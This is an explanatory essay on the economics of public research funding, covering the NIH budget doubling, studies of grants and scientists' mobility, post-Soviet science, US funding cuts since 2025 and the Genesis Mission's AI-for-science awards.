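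The imbalance between postdocs and faculty jobs in American biology predated the doubling of the NIH budget. The life sciences had about one postdoc for every two tenured faculty in 1987 and about three for every four in 1999. During the doubling, the number of postdocs in biology rose by 18 percent and the number of senior life science faculty by 13 percent. Neither group grew afterward. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s went on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen thought that no more than 20 to 30 percent of those in the 2000s could expect academic research posts.

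Much of the growth in postdocs came from people born abroad, about half of whom had also earned their doctorates abroad. Freeman and Van Reenen therefore expected a budget increase to add more researchers and raise pay less than in the years after Sputnik, when the new scientists were mostly American. This qualifies Goolsbee's argument about wages, at least while the country admits foreign researchers freely. Even so, the price of biomedical research, which includes researchers' pay, rose about 6 percent relative to consumer prices over the five years. As a result, the doubling increased NIH spending by 66 percent after adjusting for research prices, compared with 76 percent after adjusting for consumer prices. The figures don't show how much of the relative price increase the doubling caused.

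### Who held the grants

The average age of scientists winning their first R01 rose from 35 in 1970 to 43 in 2005. The share of grants going to people aged 35 and under fell from 22 percent in 1980 to 3 percent in 2005. The trend began long before the NIH budget doubled, and Freeman and Van Reenen attribute most of it to changes in how laboratories work, with young researchers spending longer in other people's teams. They instead criticize the NIH for not using its large amount of new money to improve the prospects of students and postdocs.

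Scientists who already had the most funding did particularly well. Mike Lauer, then the NIH official in charge of outside grants, and a colleague, Deepshikha Roychowdhury, examined awards from 1985 to 2020. Research Professional News' *Top researchers—often old, white and male—gain most from budget shifts* reports that they found the share going to the best-funded 1 percent rose significantly between 1998 and 2003, and rose again in 2013, when the budget was cut. By 2020, about 300 researchers received roughly $420 million more than they would have under the 1998 distribution, enough for about 800 grants. Lauer thought established laboratories were better placed to respond when money arrived quickly, since a new assistant professor has no spare staff to put on a second project.

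NIH grants have since become much harder to win. The agency once funded 60 percent of applications and now funds about 10 percent, according to Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants?*, an interview with Lauer after he left the agency in 2025.

### A steadier path

Freeman and Van Reenen mainly advised the government to stop treating "doubling" as a goal, and instead to decide what share of national income should go to research and move towards it gradually. In the example above, adding the same 500 grants over twenty years instead of five would keep a finishing trainee's chance of a grant between 34 and 40 percent throughout. That chance would still fall to 25 percent at the end, but from a much lower peak.

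Gradual growth also causes less total disruption if disruption increases faster than the size of the change, as they assumed. Opening five laboratories at once, for example, is likely to be more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If disruption rises with the square of the number of grants added in a year, adding 100 grants a year for five years causes 5 × 100² = 50,000 units of disruption. Adding 25 a year for 20 years causes 20 × 25² = 12,500, a quarter as much.

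They acknowledged that a sudden jump would be better if most of the cost were a fixed, one-off expense, though they thought this unlikely. Their calculation also leaves out most of the benefit of having results sooner. That is reasonable for biology in general, which has no end date, but not for a programme with a deadline, such as developing penicillin for the wartime army.

Congress sets budgets every year, so it can't easily promise steady funding. Freeman and Van Reenen suggested that each grant carry an extra overhead payment, which universities would save and use to support researchers when budgets stopped growing. They also proposed moving some of the money for research tax credits into a fund to stabilize spending on basic science. They admitted that the likely results of both ideas were hard to assess.

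Their case for favoring younger scientists is stronger. A project produces findings that anyone can use, and it also trains the person who does it. Of two equally good applicants, the younger has more years to use what they learn, so the public gets more for its money. Giving scientists grants earlier in their careers should also make science more attractive to students choosing a career.

Making grants larger does not by itself save researchers' time. The National Science Foundation tried larger grants after budget officials complained that scientists were spending too long on proposals. Between 1997 and 2006 it raised its average award by 72 percent but the number of awards by only 13 percent. Scientists responded by submitting 58 percent more proposals, and the success rate fell from 30 to 21 percent. The average winner wrote 2.2 proposals per award, up from 1.7.

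### What the extra money produced

It is hard to show that the doubling led to more science. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew steadily after 1999, with no obvious jump, and biology's share of American scientific articles did not rise even though its share of the basic research budget did. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, who compared scientists who just won an NIH grant with those who just missed one and found only a small difference in publications, though a larger one for younger scientists. The difference may be small partly because those who missed out found other money. The doubling may still have helped, since nobody knows what the laboratories would have produced on the old budget, and counting papers doesn't measure their quality.

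The effect on patents is clearer. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019), the study of NIH funding rules mentioned at the start, estimates that an extra $10 million for a research area leads to 2.7 more private patents, or about one for every two or three grants. The 2015 draft estimated 2.3 more patents.

The natural experiment comes from how the NIH awards grants. Committees organised by scientific topic, such as cell signalling, score the proposals, and institutes organised mostly by disease, such as the National Cancer Institute, pay for them. Each institute has to fund proposals in order of their rank within the committee that scored them until its money runs out. A proposal that came fifth in a committee with many excellent applications therefore gets the same priority as one that came fifth in a committee with weaker applications,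 and of two proposals of similar quality, one can be funded and the other rejected.

Azoulay and his three co-authors looked at the 25 proposals on either side of each institute's cutoff. If chance decided which of these won, every research area would get money for half of its proposals in that group. They called the difference between this and what the area really got its windfall:

windfall = actual funding near the cutoff − expected funding near the cutoff

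Their illustration uses a smaller group of ten proposals near the cutoff, each for $2 million. Five are for cancer research on cell signalling and five are for cancer research on tumour physiology, with the same average scores in both areas. Expected funding for each area is therefore $5 million. Cell signalling receives two grants worth $4 million in total, while tumour physiology receives three worth $6 million. If companies later patent more in areas that had positive windfalls, the scientific promise of those areas is unlikely to be the reason.

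The study covers 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005 and patents up to 2012. To allow for crowding out, Azoulay and colleagues counted every private patent that drew on similar science, whether or not it cited NIH-funded work. If public money had only replaced research that companies would have paid for, this total would not have risen.

Half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. Congress may fund diabetes research, and a company may use the results in a heart device. This increases the public return on research but limits how precisely a government can target one disease.

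The estimate of 2.7 patents can't easily be converted into a number of medicines. Only about 2 percent of the private patents in the data concerned drugs that had reached late clinical trials, and even after twenty years fewer than 5 percent of grants had produced research cited in a patent on an approved drug. The windfalls were also small and reached only a few research areas at a time, so they could not have raised biologists' wages or greatly increased the number of postdocs nationwide. The estimate therefore doesn't measure what the average dollar of the doubling achieved.

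### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

Scientists applying to the NIH usually choose their own topics, and the agency picks among their proposals. For a small part of its budget, the agency instead publishes a request for applications on a particular subject and sets money aside for it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to work on something different.

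He needed a measure of how different one subject is from another, and took it from the software that suggests related articles in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. The software compares the terms in two documents. Each term gets a weight that rises with how prominently the document uses it and falls with how common it is in the whole literature:

weight of term *j* in document *x* = *λ*ⱼₓ × √(1 ÷ *f*ⱼ)

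similarity of *a* and *b* = sum over all terms of (weight in *a* × weight in *b*)

Here *λ*ⱼₓ depends mainly on how often document *x* uses the term, and *f*ⱼ is the term's frequency across all documents. A common word like "patients" adds little to the similarity of two papers that both use it. A shared term that is a hundred times rarer adds a hundred times as much if the papers use it just as prominently.

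Myers compared each request with each scientist's earlier papers to score how similar they were. Proposals do not have to match a request exactly, so he estimated how far applicants' proposals had moved from their earlier work and used this to predict how far non-applicants would have had to move. There were about 140,000 potential applicants and more than 20 million pairs of scientists and requests. On average, a scientist had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of applying to a given request.

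He then compared how strongly the decision to apply depended on similarity and on the money available. A larger sum attracts more rivals, which makes money seem less attractive to applicants than it is. To correct for this, he predicted every scientist's chance of applying and added up the predictions to estimate the competition each could expect. When he held expected competition constant, the estimated effect of money was about 70 percent stronger in one version of the model, but similarity still mattered more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the closest 1 percent of scientists to a request has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

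The best-known estimate is that a funder has to offer a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, to get a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation. It comes from the working paper's abstract, which is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The two numbers are consistent with an ordinary grant of about a third of a million dollars a year, close to the NIH average in 2003. In the published abstract, the amount is described only as substantial, but the fourfold estimate also appears in the paper's appendix.

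One standard deviation is a short distance, and most outsiders would see the projects in Myers's example as the same kind of work. The example is a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A close next project would be testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and a project about one standard deviation further away would be testing one against a relative of HIV, again in monkeys.

Part of the cost is equipment, since a single instrument in a biology laboratory often costs more than $100,000. The rest comes from specialised knowledge, habits of thought and personal taste, which the estimate can't separate. Changing subject could cost much less in a field that needs little equipment.

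The choice of topics may also bias the result. NIH staff told Myers that they use requests to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. Scientists may have been avoiding those subjects because they looked unpromising. If so, part of the fourfold premium pays them to accept worse prospects, and getting them to switch to a popular subject would cost less. Pressure from Congress may bias the result in the opposite direction, because patient groups tend to lobby for diseases where the science looks promising.

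Myers also estimated how much research the grants produced, and concluded in the published paper that targeted grants may more than repay their extra cost because they attract more productive scientists. In the earlier working paper, the estimated costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about equal.

### Starting a new field quickly

Given Myers's estimate, a funder in a hurry needs to know how many scientists already work close to the new subject. The closest 1 percent of the NIH's 140,000 potential applicants is about 1,400 people. A programme that needs a few hundred laboratories may find them within this group without paying an unusual premium. If it has to persuade 300 laboratories to move by a full standard deviation, the extra cost at Myers's price is $300 million a year, enough for about 900 ordinary grants. Larger moves should cost more still, but these data contain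 little evidence about them because so few scientists attempted any.

The scientists Myers studied could always ignore a request and apply for an ordinary grant in their own subject. A dominant funder can also redirect people without paying a premium, by cutting those ordinary grants. The Mansfield Amendment and the later cuts to physics worked this way, but the government had little control over where the physicists went.

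A short programme is unlikely to move many scientists to a new subject for long, because a scientist who buys new equipment and learns a new literature needs several years to make the switch worthwhile. Dinerstein's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* quotes the working paper's statement that "much larger, sustained" investment would probably be necessary for meaningful long-run change. Freeman and Van Reenen's advice on steady growth is consistent with this view.

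Changing subject also seems to make scientists less effective, at least for a time. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, a large study of papers and patents, found that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work has. An anonymous referee, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the study had not sufficiently explored the benefits of moving. The referee also suggested other explanations for the lower impact, such as changes in what journals prefer. A government that wants to establish a new subject may also care less about low early impact than a journal would.

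A funder could instead recruit students, who have no laboratory to re-equip and little reputation to lose, but they also face a penalty for changing discipline. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people applying to doctoral programmes in a new discipline were less likely to be admitted. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. Some of this may reflect missing training, which a funder could provide by paying for a preparatory year. Connections also seem to matter. The admissions penalty was about three-quarters smaller when one of the applicant's recommendation letters came from someone who published in the new discipline. This result is only suggestive, since applicants who can get such a letter may already know more about the subject. If connections do help, a funder could bring in more outsiders by paying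 established researchers in the field to take them on for a summer before they apply.

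## When public money is withdrawn: Russia after 1991 and the United States since 2025

A scientist who loses public funding can find another funder, take a job outside research or move abroad. Scientists faced this choice on the largest scale in modern times after the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. The state had paid for about 97 percent of Soviet science, and Russia could no longer afford to. Dezhina and Graham (2002) report in *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* that federal spending on civilian science fell by about four-fifths over the 1990s. By 1998, the number of people working in R&D in Russia had fallen to 44 percent of its 1990 level.

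Staff numbers fell more slowly than budgets because institutes almost stopped buying equipment and spent what they had on salaries, which were still among the lowest in the economy. Many researchers kept a post in name while earning their living elsewhere, so the real loss of staff was probably larger than the official figures show.

Far more Russian researchers left science for other work at home than emigrated. Estimates of how many emigrated between 1993 and 1996 run from 7,000 to 40,000. Dezhina and Graham cite an estimate that for each scientist who went abroad, ten others took jobs outside science in Russia. The ratio is rough because nobody counted either group properly. About 70 percent of those who emigrated around 1990, many of them already well known, continued their scientific careers, compared with only 20 to 40 percent of those who emigrated in 1992 and 1993.

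In *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, Ganguli studied more than 15,000 Russians who had been publishing in the top Soviet journals, and found that those who emigrated were younger and more productive than those who stayed, and more often men. Close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to the United States in the 1990s, according to *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge* (Ganguli, 2014). Borjas and Doran found that nearly 10 percent of Soviet mathematicians left the country.

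### Emergency grants worth a year's salary

In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million over two years to support scientists in the former Soviet Union. His foundation wanted to pay them within months, so it skipped peer review. Anyone who had published at least three articles in approved journals since 1988 could apply for $500 in cash, about a year's salary. Applicants had to certify that they would spend most of 1993 on their research, had worked abroad for at most three months in 1992 and had earned at most $1,000 that year.

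A draft of *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) used the rule as a natural experiment. Suppose two physicists each published two articles in 1992. One had also published an article in 1988 and qualified for the grant, while the other's earlier article came out in 1987 and did not count. The two are otherwise much alike, so a later difference between groups of such scientists probably comes from the grant.

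Many eligible scientists never applied, and mistakes in matching names made some ineligible ones look like winners. Being just over the line therefore raised the recorded chance of having a grant by only about 15 percentage points. To estimate what the grant itself did, Ganguli scaled up the difference between the groups:

effect of a grant = difference in outcome at the cutoff ÷ difference in the share with a grant

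Scientists just over the line published about 0.4 more articles between 1994 and 1997, which implies roughly 2.7 extra articles per grant. The full version of the calculation, which adjusts for career age and for trends on either side of the line, gives smaller numbers:

| | Scientists just below the cutoff | Estimated effect of a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Articles, 1994–97 | 1.7 | +1.9 |
| Articles, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 |
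| Still publishing, 1994–97 | 60% | +8 points (not significant) |
| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points |
| Emigrated after 1993, among those still publishing | 10% | −12 points (not significant) |

Ganguli put the cost at about $100 per additional article. Scaling up a small difference also scales up any error in it, but a second method gives a similar answer. In a comparison of scientists on either side of the eligibility cutoff, whether or not they applied, the eligible ones published 20 percent more each year. Since eligibility raised the chance of a grant by only 15 percentage points, this too implies that a grant more than doubled recipients' output.

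The effect of one year's pay lasted surprisingly long. The money may have supported people through the worst years until conditions improved, or they may have taken it as a sign that more funding would follow. The study cannot separate these explanations.

The effect on staying in science came from scientists outside Moscow. In the capital, $500 bought less, and scientists had more chances of other work or grants. But the grant reduced emigration only in Moscow, by an estimated 32 percentage points. Only 10 percent of the comparison group emigrated, so the direction of that estimate is more believable than its size. The study counts people as staying in science if they published at least one article and as emigrating if they published from a foreign address, so it misses emigrants who gave up research.

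About 2,000 of the highest-ranked scientists each received another $1,000 to divide among their research teams, which was meant to hold the teams together. They published about 8 percent more than similar scientists without the extra money, and they were 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate. Ganguli suggests that staying productive kept foreign jobs open to them.

The published article, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017), counts more than 28,000 grantees and keeps the main conclusions about publishing and staying in science. It attributes the high return to how little money there was for so many trained people, the opposite of the shortage of researchers that Goolsbee described.

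### What remained in the Soviet science cities

The Soviet government had also created or expanded 95 middle-sized towns for research, most of it military, and moved scientists there from around the country. *The long-run effects of R&D place-based policies* (Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, 2020) examines these towns about twenty years after the Soviet collapse. Unlike the American wartime clusters, they abruptly lost state support, as Russian government spending on R&D fell by about three-quarters as a share of the economy, which was itself shrinking.

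Soviet officials had chosen the sites of science cities mainly because they were easy to hide or supervise, with little thought for commercial prospects. Schweiger and colleagues matched 84 municipalities containing science cities with others that had been similar in geography, population growth and nearby industry. They also matched towns closed to outsiders with other closed towns, such as those with military bases.

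The science cities now had more graduates, more jobs in research and computing, and more patents than the places they were matched with. The same three economists report in a summary for CEPR, an economists' network, that highly skilled workers in the science cities earned about $250 a month more, and less skilled workers $100 to $120 more.

Fourteen of the towns regained government support in the 2000s. Leaving them out hardly changes the results for education and pay, but in the 2020 draft it reduces the estimated effect on patents by about 65 percent. Current funding therefore seems to matter a good deal for invention, although the government may have chosen to support towns that were already the most inventive.

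*The Long-Run Effects of R&D Place-Based Policies* (2022) attributes the science cities' lasting advantage to agglomeration and to persistence, meaning that many skilled people could not or would not move away, rather than to local governments' spending patterns. But the comparison is between towns, so it does not show that Soviet science survived. A science city could have lost half its researchers and still have had many more than a town that never had any. The article tentatively estimates that a government would have to pay skilled workers a subsidy of about 150 percent of the local wage to produce the same concentration in a market economy.

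### American laboratories that lost money before 2025

In the United States, a university researcher who loses federal money has a better chance of finding a company to fund the work instead. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues followed about 18,000 people on research grants at 22 universities from 2001 to 2017. They looked for years when federal funding for a narrow field, such as cardiovascular disease, temporarily fell by at least 40 percent, and compared researchers already working in that field with researchers whose fields never had such a cut.

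After a cut, researchers' total funding fell by 14 percent. Private funding rose by 29 percent in fields that had any, but this made up only part of the loss. The effects on their work were mixed:

- Their chance of founding a high-tech start-up fell by about 80 percent of the average rate, mostly among graduate students and postdocs.
- They published about 15 percent fewer papers. The missing papers were mainly the more basic and more cited kind.
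- Their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, but other inventors cited the additional patents less.

Babina and colleagues think that much of the increase in patents after a budget cut reflects who owned the results. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish their findings or start a company with them, while industry contracts usually give the sponsor broad rights. When a private company owned one of these researchers' patents, that company was funding the research in more than 40 percent of cases, compared with the 1.6 percent expected from random matching.

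Private money may help less when the government cuts funding for many fields at once. The study covers fields that lost funding one at a time, so the affected researchers could approach companies without every other department doing the same.

*Cutting the Innovation Engine* mainly shows what happened to researchers' output. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on where people went. It studies R01 grants that the NIH renewed between 2005 and 2018. In more than a fifth of the renewals, over 30 days passed between the end of the old funding and the arrival of the new. The team linked university payrolls to tax records to see what happened to everyone paid from the grants.

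In laboratories with only one R01, a funding gap raised the share of staff who no longer worked anywhere in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40 percent, and the effect lasted for at least five years. About half of these people were missing from the 2020 census, which counts everyone living in the country. So of every 1,000 people in such laboratories, a gap pushed about 30 out of American employment, and about 15 of those seem to have left the country. Most of the 30 stopped publishing or published much less, so few were continuing their research abroad.

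Graduate students and postdocs were affected most. Their chance of leaving American employment rose by 6.1 percentage points, while the study found no effect on faculty, to whom universities have longer-term commitments. Foreign-born staff were about half as likely as American-born staff to leave American employment, perhaps because their visas tied them to a university. Nearly all the foreign-born staff who left these jobs also left the country, compared with about 30 percent of the American-born. People whose grants were interrupted but who kept working in the United States earned 20 percent less than similar people whose grants continued without a break.

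Laboratories with several R01 grants showed no effect, which makes the result more convincing, because any other problem in biomedical research should have affected them too. A second grant was enough to keep people employed until the first one resumed, so a little money might have prevented the losses. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, which suggests that many laboratories could not cover salaries for even a month or two.

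### Cuts since January 2025

The disruption since President Trump's second term began in January 2025 is much wider. The administration has cut or frozen up to $174 billion in federal grants, according to a tracking tool cited in *Meet the researchers leaving the US because of Trump's funding cuts*, by the Associated Press reporter Ramakrishnan (2026). That total includes frozen grants, which agencies may still pay. It also exceeds the federal government's entire R&D spending in 2022, so much of the money was probably for purposes other than research.

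For 2026 the president asked Congress to cut the NIH by about 40 percent and the National Science Foundation by more than half. In early 2026 Congress rejected most of these cuts, keeping the NIH's budget roughly level and reducing the foundation's by a few percent. The prospects for 2027 look worse, since the White House science adviser said in July 2026 that total federal research funding would fall, while the administration was also moving money towards AI.

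If the total budget stays level, a laboratory can still lose staff when its own grant arrives late or not at all. Tham and colleagues found that laboratories lost people even when the NIH eventually paid their grants. Their estimate may be too low for the current situation, because a postdoc who lost a job in 2015 could apply to a nearby laboratory that still had money. When agencies delay grants across the country, there are fewer such laboratories.

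Researchers also do not know who will choose future projects. The Office of Management and Budget has proposed a rule that could give political appointees more control over grants, and Congress has delayed a final decision until December 2026. A White House spokesperson told the Associated Press that Trump was "ending waste" and funding "real science".

More than 10,000 employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics left the US government in 2025, according to Slashdot's *US Government Lost More Than 10,000 STEM PhDs Last Year*, which reposted an article from the journal *Science*. Some will have retired, and others may now be doing research at a university or company.

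Universities are training fewer replacements. Ramakrishnan reports, using figures from the Association of American Universities, that major research universities accepted 15 percent fewer applicants to doctoral programmes for autumn 2026 than a year earlier. Physics departments had already started to shrink. In April 2025 the American Institute of Physics predicted a fall of about 13 percent in first-year graduate students, and APS News (2026) reported that a later survey had confirmed the prediction. Both funding cuts and visa problems contributed to the decline. Because a physics doctorate takes about six years, most of the resulting shortage will appear in the early 2030s, whatever Congress does in the meantime.

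### How many have left the country

Nobody has a national count of scientists who have emigrated. The best measurements come from physics, where the American Institute of Physics asks new doctoral graduates where they are living the winter after they finish. Among graduates who were not American citizens, the share living abroad rose from 16 percent for the class of 2024 to 29 percent for the class of 2025 (Mulvey 2026, *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US*). Among American citizens, it rose from 9 to around 12 percent (Zhang 2026, *Physics PhDs Are Leaving the US at a Record-high Rate*). The institute found that the overall share leaving was the highest in 30 years, though many physicists also left after the job market crashed around 1970.

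In a class with equal numbers of citizens and non-citizens, these figures would mean that non-citizens accounted for about four-fifths of the increase. Most of the measured change therefore comes from the departure of non-citizens whom the United States had trained and who might otherwise have stayed. The institute's report says that changes in funding and visa policy "certainly" influenced these departures, but it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

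Surveys of scientists' intentions give much more dramatic results. In one survey reported by Ramakrishnan, the share of young biomedical researchers who said they would stay in the United States was about 20 percentage points lower than the share who remembered planning to stay six months earlier. Worried respondents may remember having felt more settled than they did, which would exaggerate the drop. *Federal science funding cuts push young U.S. researchers to consider moving abroad* (Dolan, 2026) describes a smaller survey in which nine in ten early-career scientists were worried about their futures in research and more than half could not finish their current projects.

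These answers are good evidence of distress, but they don't reliably predict emigration. The measured increase among American physicists was about 3 points, although physicists are a different group from the respondents, and some respondents who want to leave may need more time. Moving abroad requires a job offer, a visa and often a partner who can also find work. The Russian experience and the NIH funding gaps suggest that many people who give up on an academic career will stay in the country and do something else. Ramakrishnan likewise found scientists looking for other funders or moving to industry.

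### Whom foreign offers attract

Canada, France, Belgium and Finland are publicizing the scientists they have recruited from American institutions. Halley Froehlich, who studies how climate change affects seafood, left the University of California, Santa Barbara, for Helsinki, where the Research Council of Finland offered about $3 million, guaranteed for five years. A married couple, both biologists at the University of California, Davis, moved to Monash University in Australia after laying off a scientist while they waited for a delayed grant. The chemist Omar Yaghi, who won a Nobel Prize in 2025, left Berkeley to direct an AI laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

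Individual cases like these do not show how many people are moving. An industry coalition that campaigns for federal research funding reported in April 2026 that foreign programmes had recruited scientists from more than half of American states, but that could mean as few as 26 people. The number of posts limits recruitment. Ramakrishnan writes that even if every European country welcomed American scientists, Europe could not find room for all of them.

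Most recruits to China's Young Thousand Talents programme were Chinese-born scientists with graduate degrees from abroad, although foreigners could also apply. Between 2011 and 2017, the programme offered more than 3,500 researchers, typically under 40, money and benefits to move to China full-time, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023).

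In a 2023 study in *Science*, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang compared 399 scientists who accepted offers between 2011 and 2013 with 73 who turned them down. Stanford SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China's “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, gives their positions before the offer:

| | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Articles a year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
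| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants a year, in 2010 dollars | $4,439 | $30,365 |

Those who accepted were in roughly the top 15 percent of active young researchers in the United States with Chinese surnames, and those who refused were in the top 10 percent. The two groups differed much more in their jobs than in their publications. Nearly all of those who refused already had a faculty post, while most of those who accepted were still working in someone else's laboratory.

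Moving to China gave the recruits their own laboratories. They then published 27 percent more papers than similar scientists who had stayed abroad, and 2.4 times as many as last author, the position usually given to the head of the laboratory. When Shi and colleagues accounted for funding and team size, the last-author ratio fell to 1.4. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from money and staff, and it was largest in chemistry and the life sciences, where research needs plenty of both. The comparison cannot rule out that the recruits were also more ambitious than the scientists they were matched with.

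Most of these recruits were going home, which is easier than moving to a new country, so a programme aimed at Americans would probably have to offer more to attract scientists of the same quality. But cuts in the United States change what a scientist gives up by leaving. The people who turned China down had secure posts and research money. The professors now moving to Finland and Australia also had faculty posts, but they could no longer count on the grants that paid for their laboratories.

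## The Genesis Mission: turning American public science towards AI

While many American scientists were losing grants, the government was moving part of the remaining money towards AI. The largest effort is the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy to build AI tools for science and get researchers to use them. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

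The order provided no money and made much of the work "subject to available appropriations". It gave the Energy Secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to find out what computers the government already had, and 270 days to try to demonstrate a working platform. The platform is meant to connect federal scientific data, supercomputers, AI models and robotic laboratories, so that AI programs can suggest experiments and help run them.

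The mission's best-known aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which means growth of about 7.2 percent a year. The aim comes from a Department of Energy press release, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), issued the same day as the order, and does not appear in the order itself. Officials have been inconsistent about what should double. In July 2026 the White House wrote of doubling the country's R&D output, which a government could also do by spending twice as much. Doubling productivity is much harder because it means doubling output per unit of input.

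The Energy Department has the data and computing power that AI for science needs. Its 17 national laboratories, some of which date from the Manhattan Project, hold decades of experimental data, and in November 2025 they had the world's three fastest supercomputers. The Washington think tank IFP cites AlphaFold, the AI system that won its makers a Nobel Prize, as an example of how such data can be used. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, which began as a collection of protein structures started by Brookhaven National Laboratory.

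### The first two rounds of money

In December 2025 the department announced $320 million of awards, mostly to its own laboratories. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that $40 million went to the American Science Cloud, which will share data and AI models with researchers, and $30 million to a group of laboratories developing the models. Some of the other awards came from competitions that had opened in 2024, before the mission existed. The supercomputing specialist Lockwood lists $79 million for an existing scientific computing programme and $16 million for a fusion experiment, and calls the money "recolored".

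The second round was an open competition. On 17 March 2026 the department offered $293.76 million to teams from laboratories, universities and companies. Small awards pay $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, enough to test whether AI helps with a particular piece of research. Large ones pay $6 million to $15 million over three years. The money came from "prior and current fiscal year funds", according to *DOE Office of Nuclear Physics Report* (Stephenson, 2026).

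Some of the money in these two rounds was additional. The tax and spending law of July 2025, passed four months before Trump launched the mission, gave the department $150 million for AI in civilian science and $115 million for AI at its nuclear weapons agency. But even if all $265 million went into the two rounds, the other $349 million, or 57 percent, came from elsewhere in the department's budget. The true share is probably higher, because the weapons agency was handling its part of the mission separately. If none of its $115 million went into the rounds, the share rises to 76 percent.

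### The 278 projects

The department announced the winners on 22 July 2026. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) gives these figures:

| | Projects led | Institutions taking part |
|---|---|---|
| National laboratories | 87 | 16 |
| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| Companies | 19 | 157 |
| Nonprofit organisations | 4 | 13 |
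| Other | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 278 | 342 |

Universities lead 60 percent of the projects. Companies are the largest group of participants but lead only 7 percent, probably because the rules pushed applicants to find an industrial partner. Selection did not guarantee funding, since the department still had to negotiate each award and could withdraw.

The largest of the 278 projects will receive $60 million over three years to use AI in designing and running nuclear power plants. That is about a fifth of the money for all the projects, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), so the total is roughly $300 million and the other 277 projects share about $240 million. If those awards stay within the advertised ranges, fewer than 20 can be large ones, so nearly all the teams must have nine months of money and no promise of more.

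A nine-month award is unlikely to persuade many scientists to change subject for good, given how much money Myers found it takes to get biomedical researchers to switch. But most of these teams probably don't have to change subject. A materials scientist who uses AI to choose the next alloy to test has to learn a method rather than a new field.

### What the $5 billion counts

The administration announced "more than $5 billion" for the mission on the same day as the projects, and some people took this to be the value of the awards. Skinner (2026), for example, described "278 awards sharing up to $5 billion". A $5 billion total would make the average award $18 million, more than the advertised maximum, and the $60 million nuclear project would be about 1 percent of the total instead of a fifth.

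The figure is a total across agencies. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) calls it "Federal commitments" and lists research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities among the contributions. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) counts 20 agencies. Several of them put a figure on their own part:

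| Agency | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | over $1.5 billion | $200 million in fiscal 2026, $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027 |
| National Science Foundation | about $580 million | $400 million of it over four years |
| Energy Department | over $250 million | the July awards |
| NASA | over $100 million | the next few years |

These come to about $2.4 billion, or roughly half the total. The White House did not break down the rest. It may include contributions from the NIH and the Agriculture Department, the Energy Department's earlier awards, and perhaps a value for data and facilities the government already owned.

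Little of the $5 billion seems to be new money. More than half of the itemised sum is the Defense Department's $1.3 billion for 2027, which Congress had not approved when the Pentagon announced it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that the $5 billion would come from the budgets of the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). The foundation said in a statement that it is also encouraging applicants to its existing programmes to align their proposals with the mission, which could change what people work on without any extra spending.

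### The 2027 budget request

Most of the mission's scientific work falls under the Energy Department's Office of Science, the largest federal funder of basic research in the physical sciences. For 2027 the president asked Congress to cut its budget by 13 percent. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) compares the request with the 2026 budget and with a House spending bill, in billions of dollars:

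| | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic energy sciences | 2.68 | 2.15 | 2.78 |
| High energy (particle) physics | 1.24 | 1.12 | 1.26 |
| Advanced computing | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Biological and environmental research | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Fusion | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Whole Office of Science | 8.25 | 7.14 | 8.53 |
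| New Office of AI and Quantum | none | 1.20 | none |

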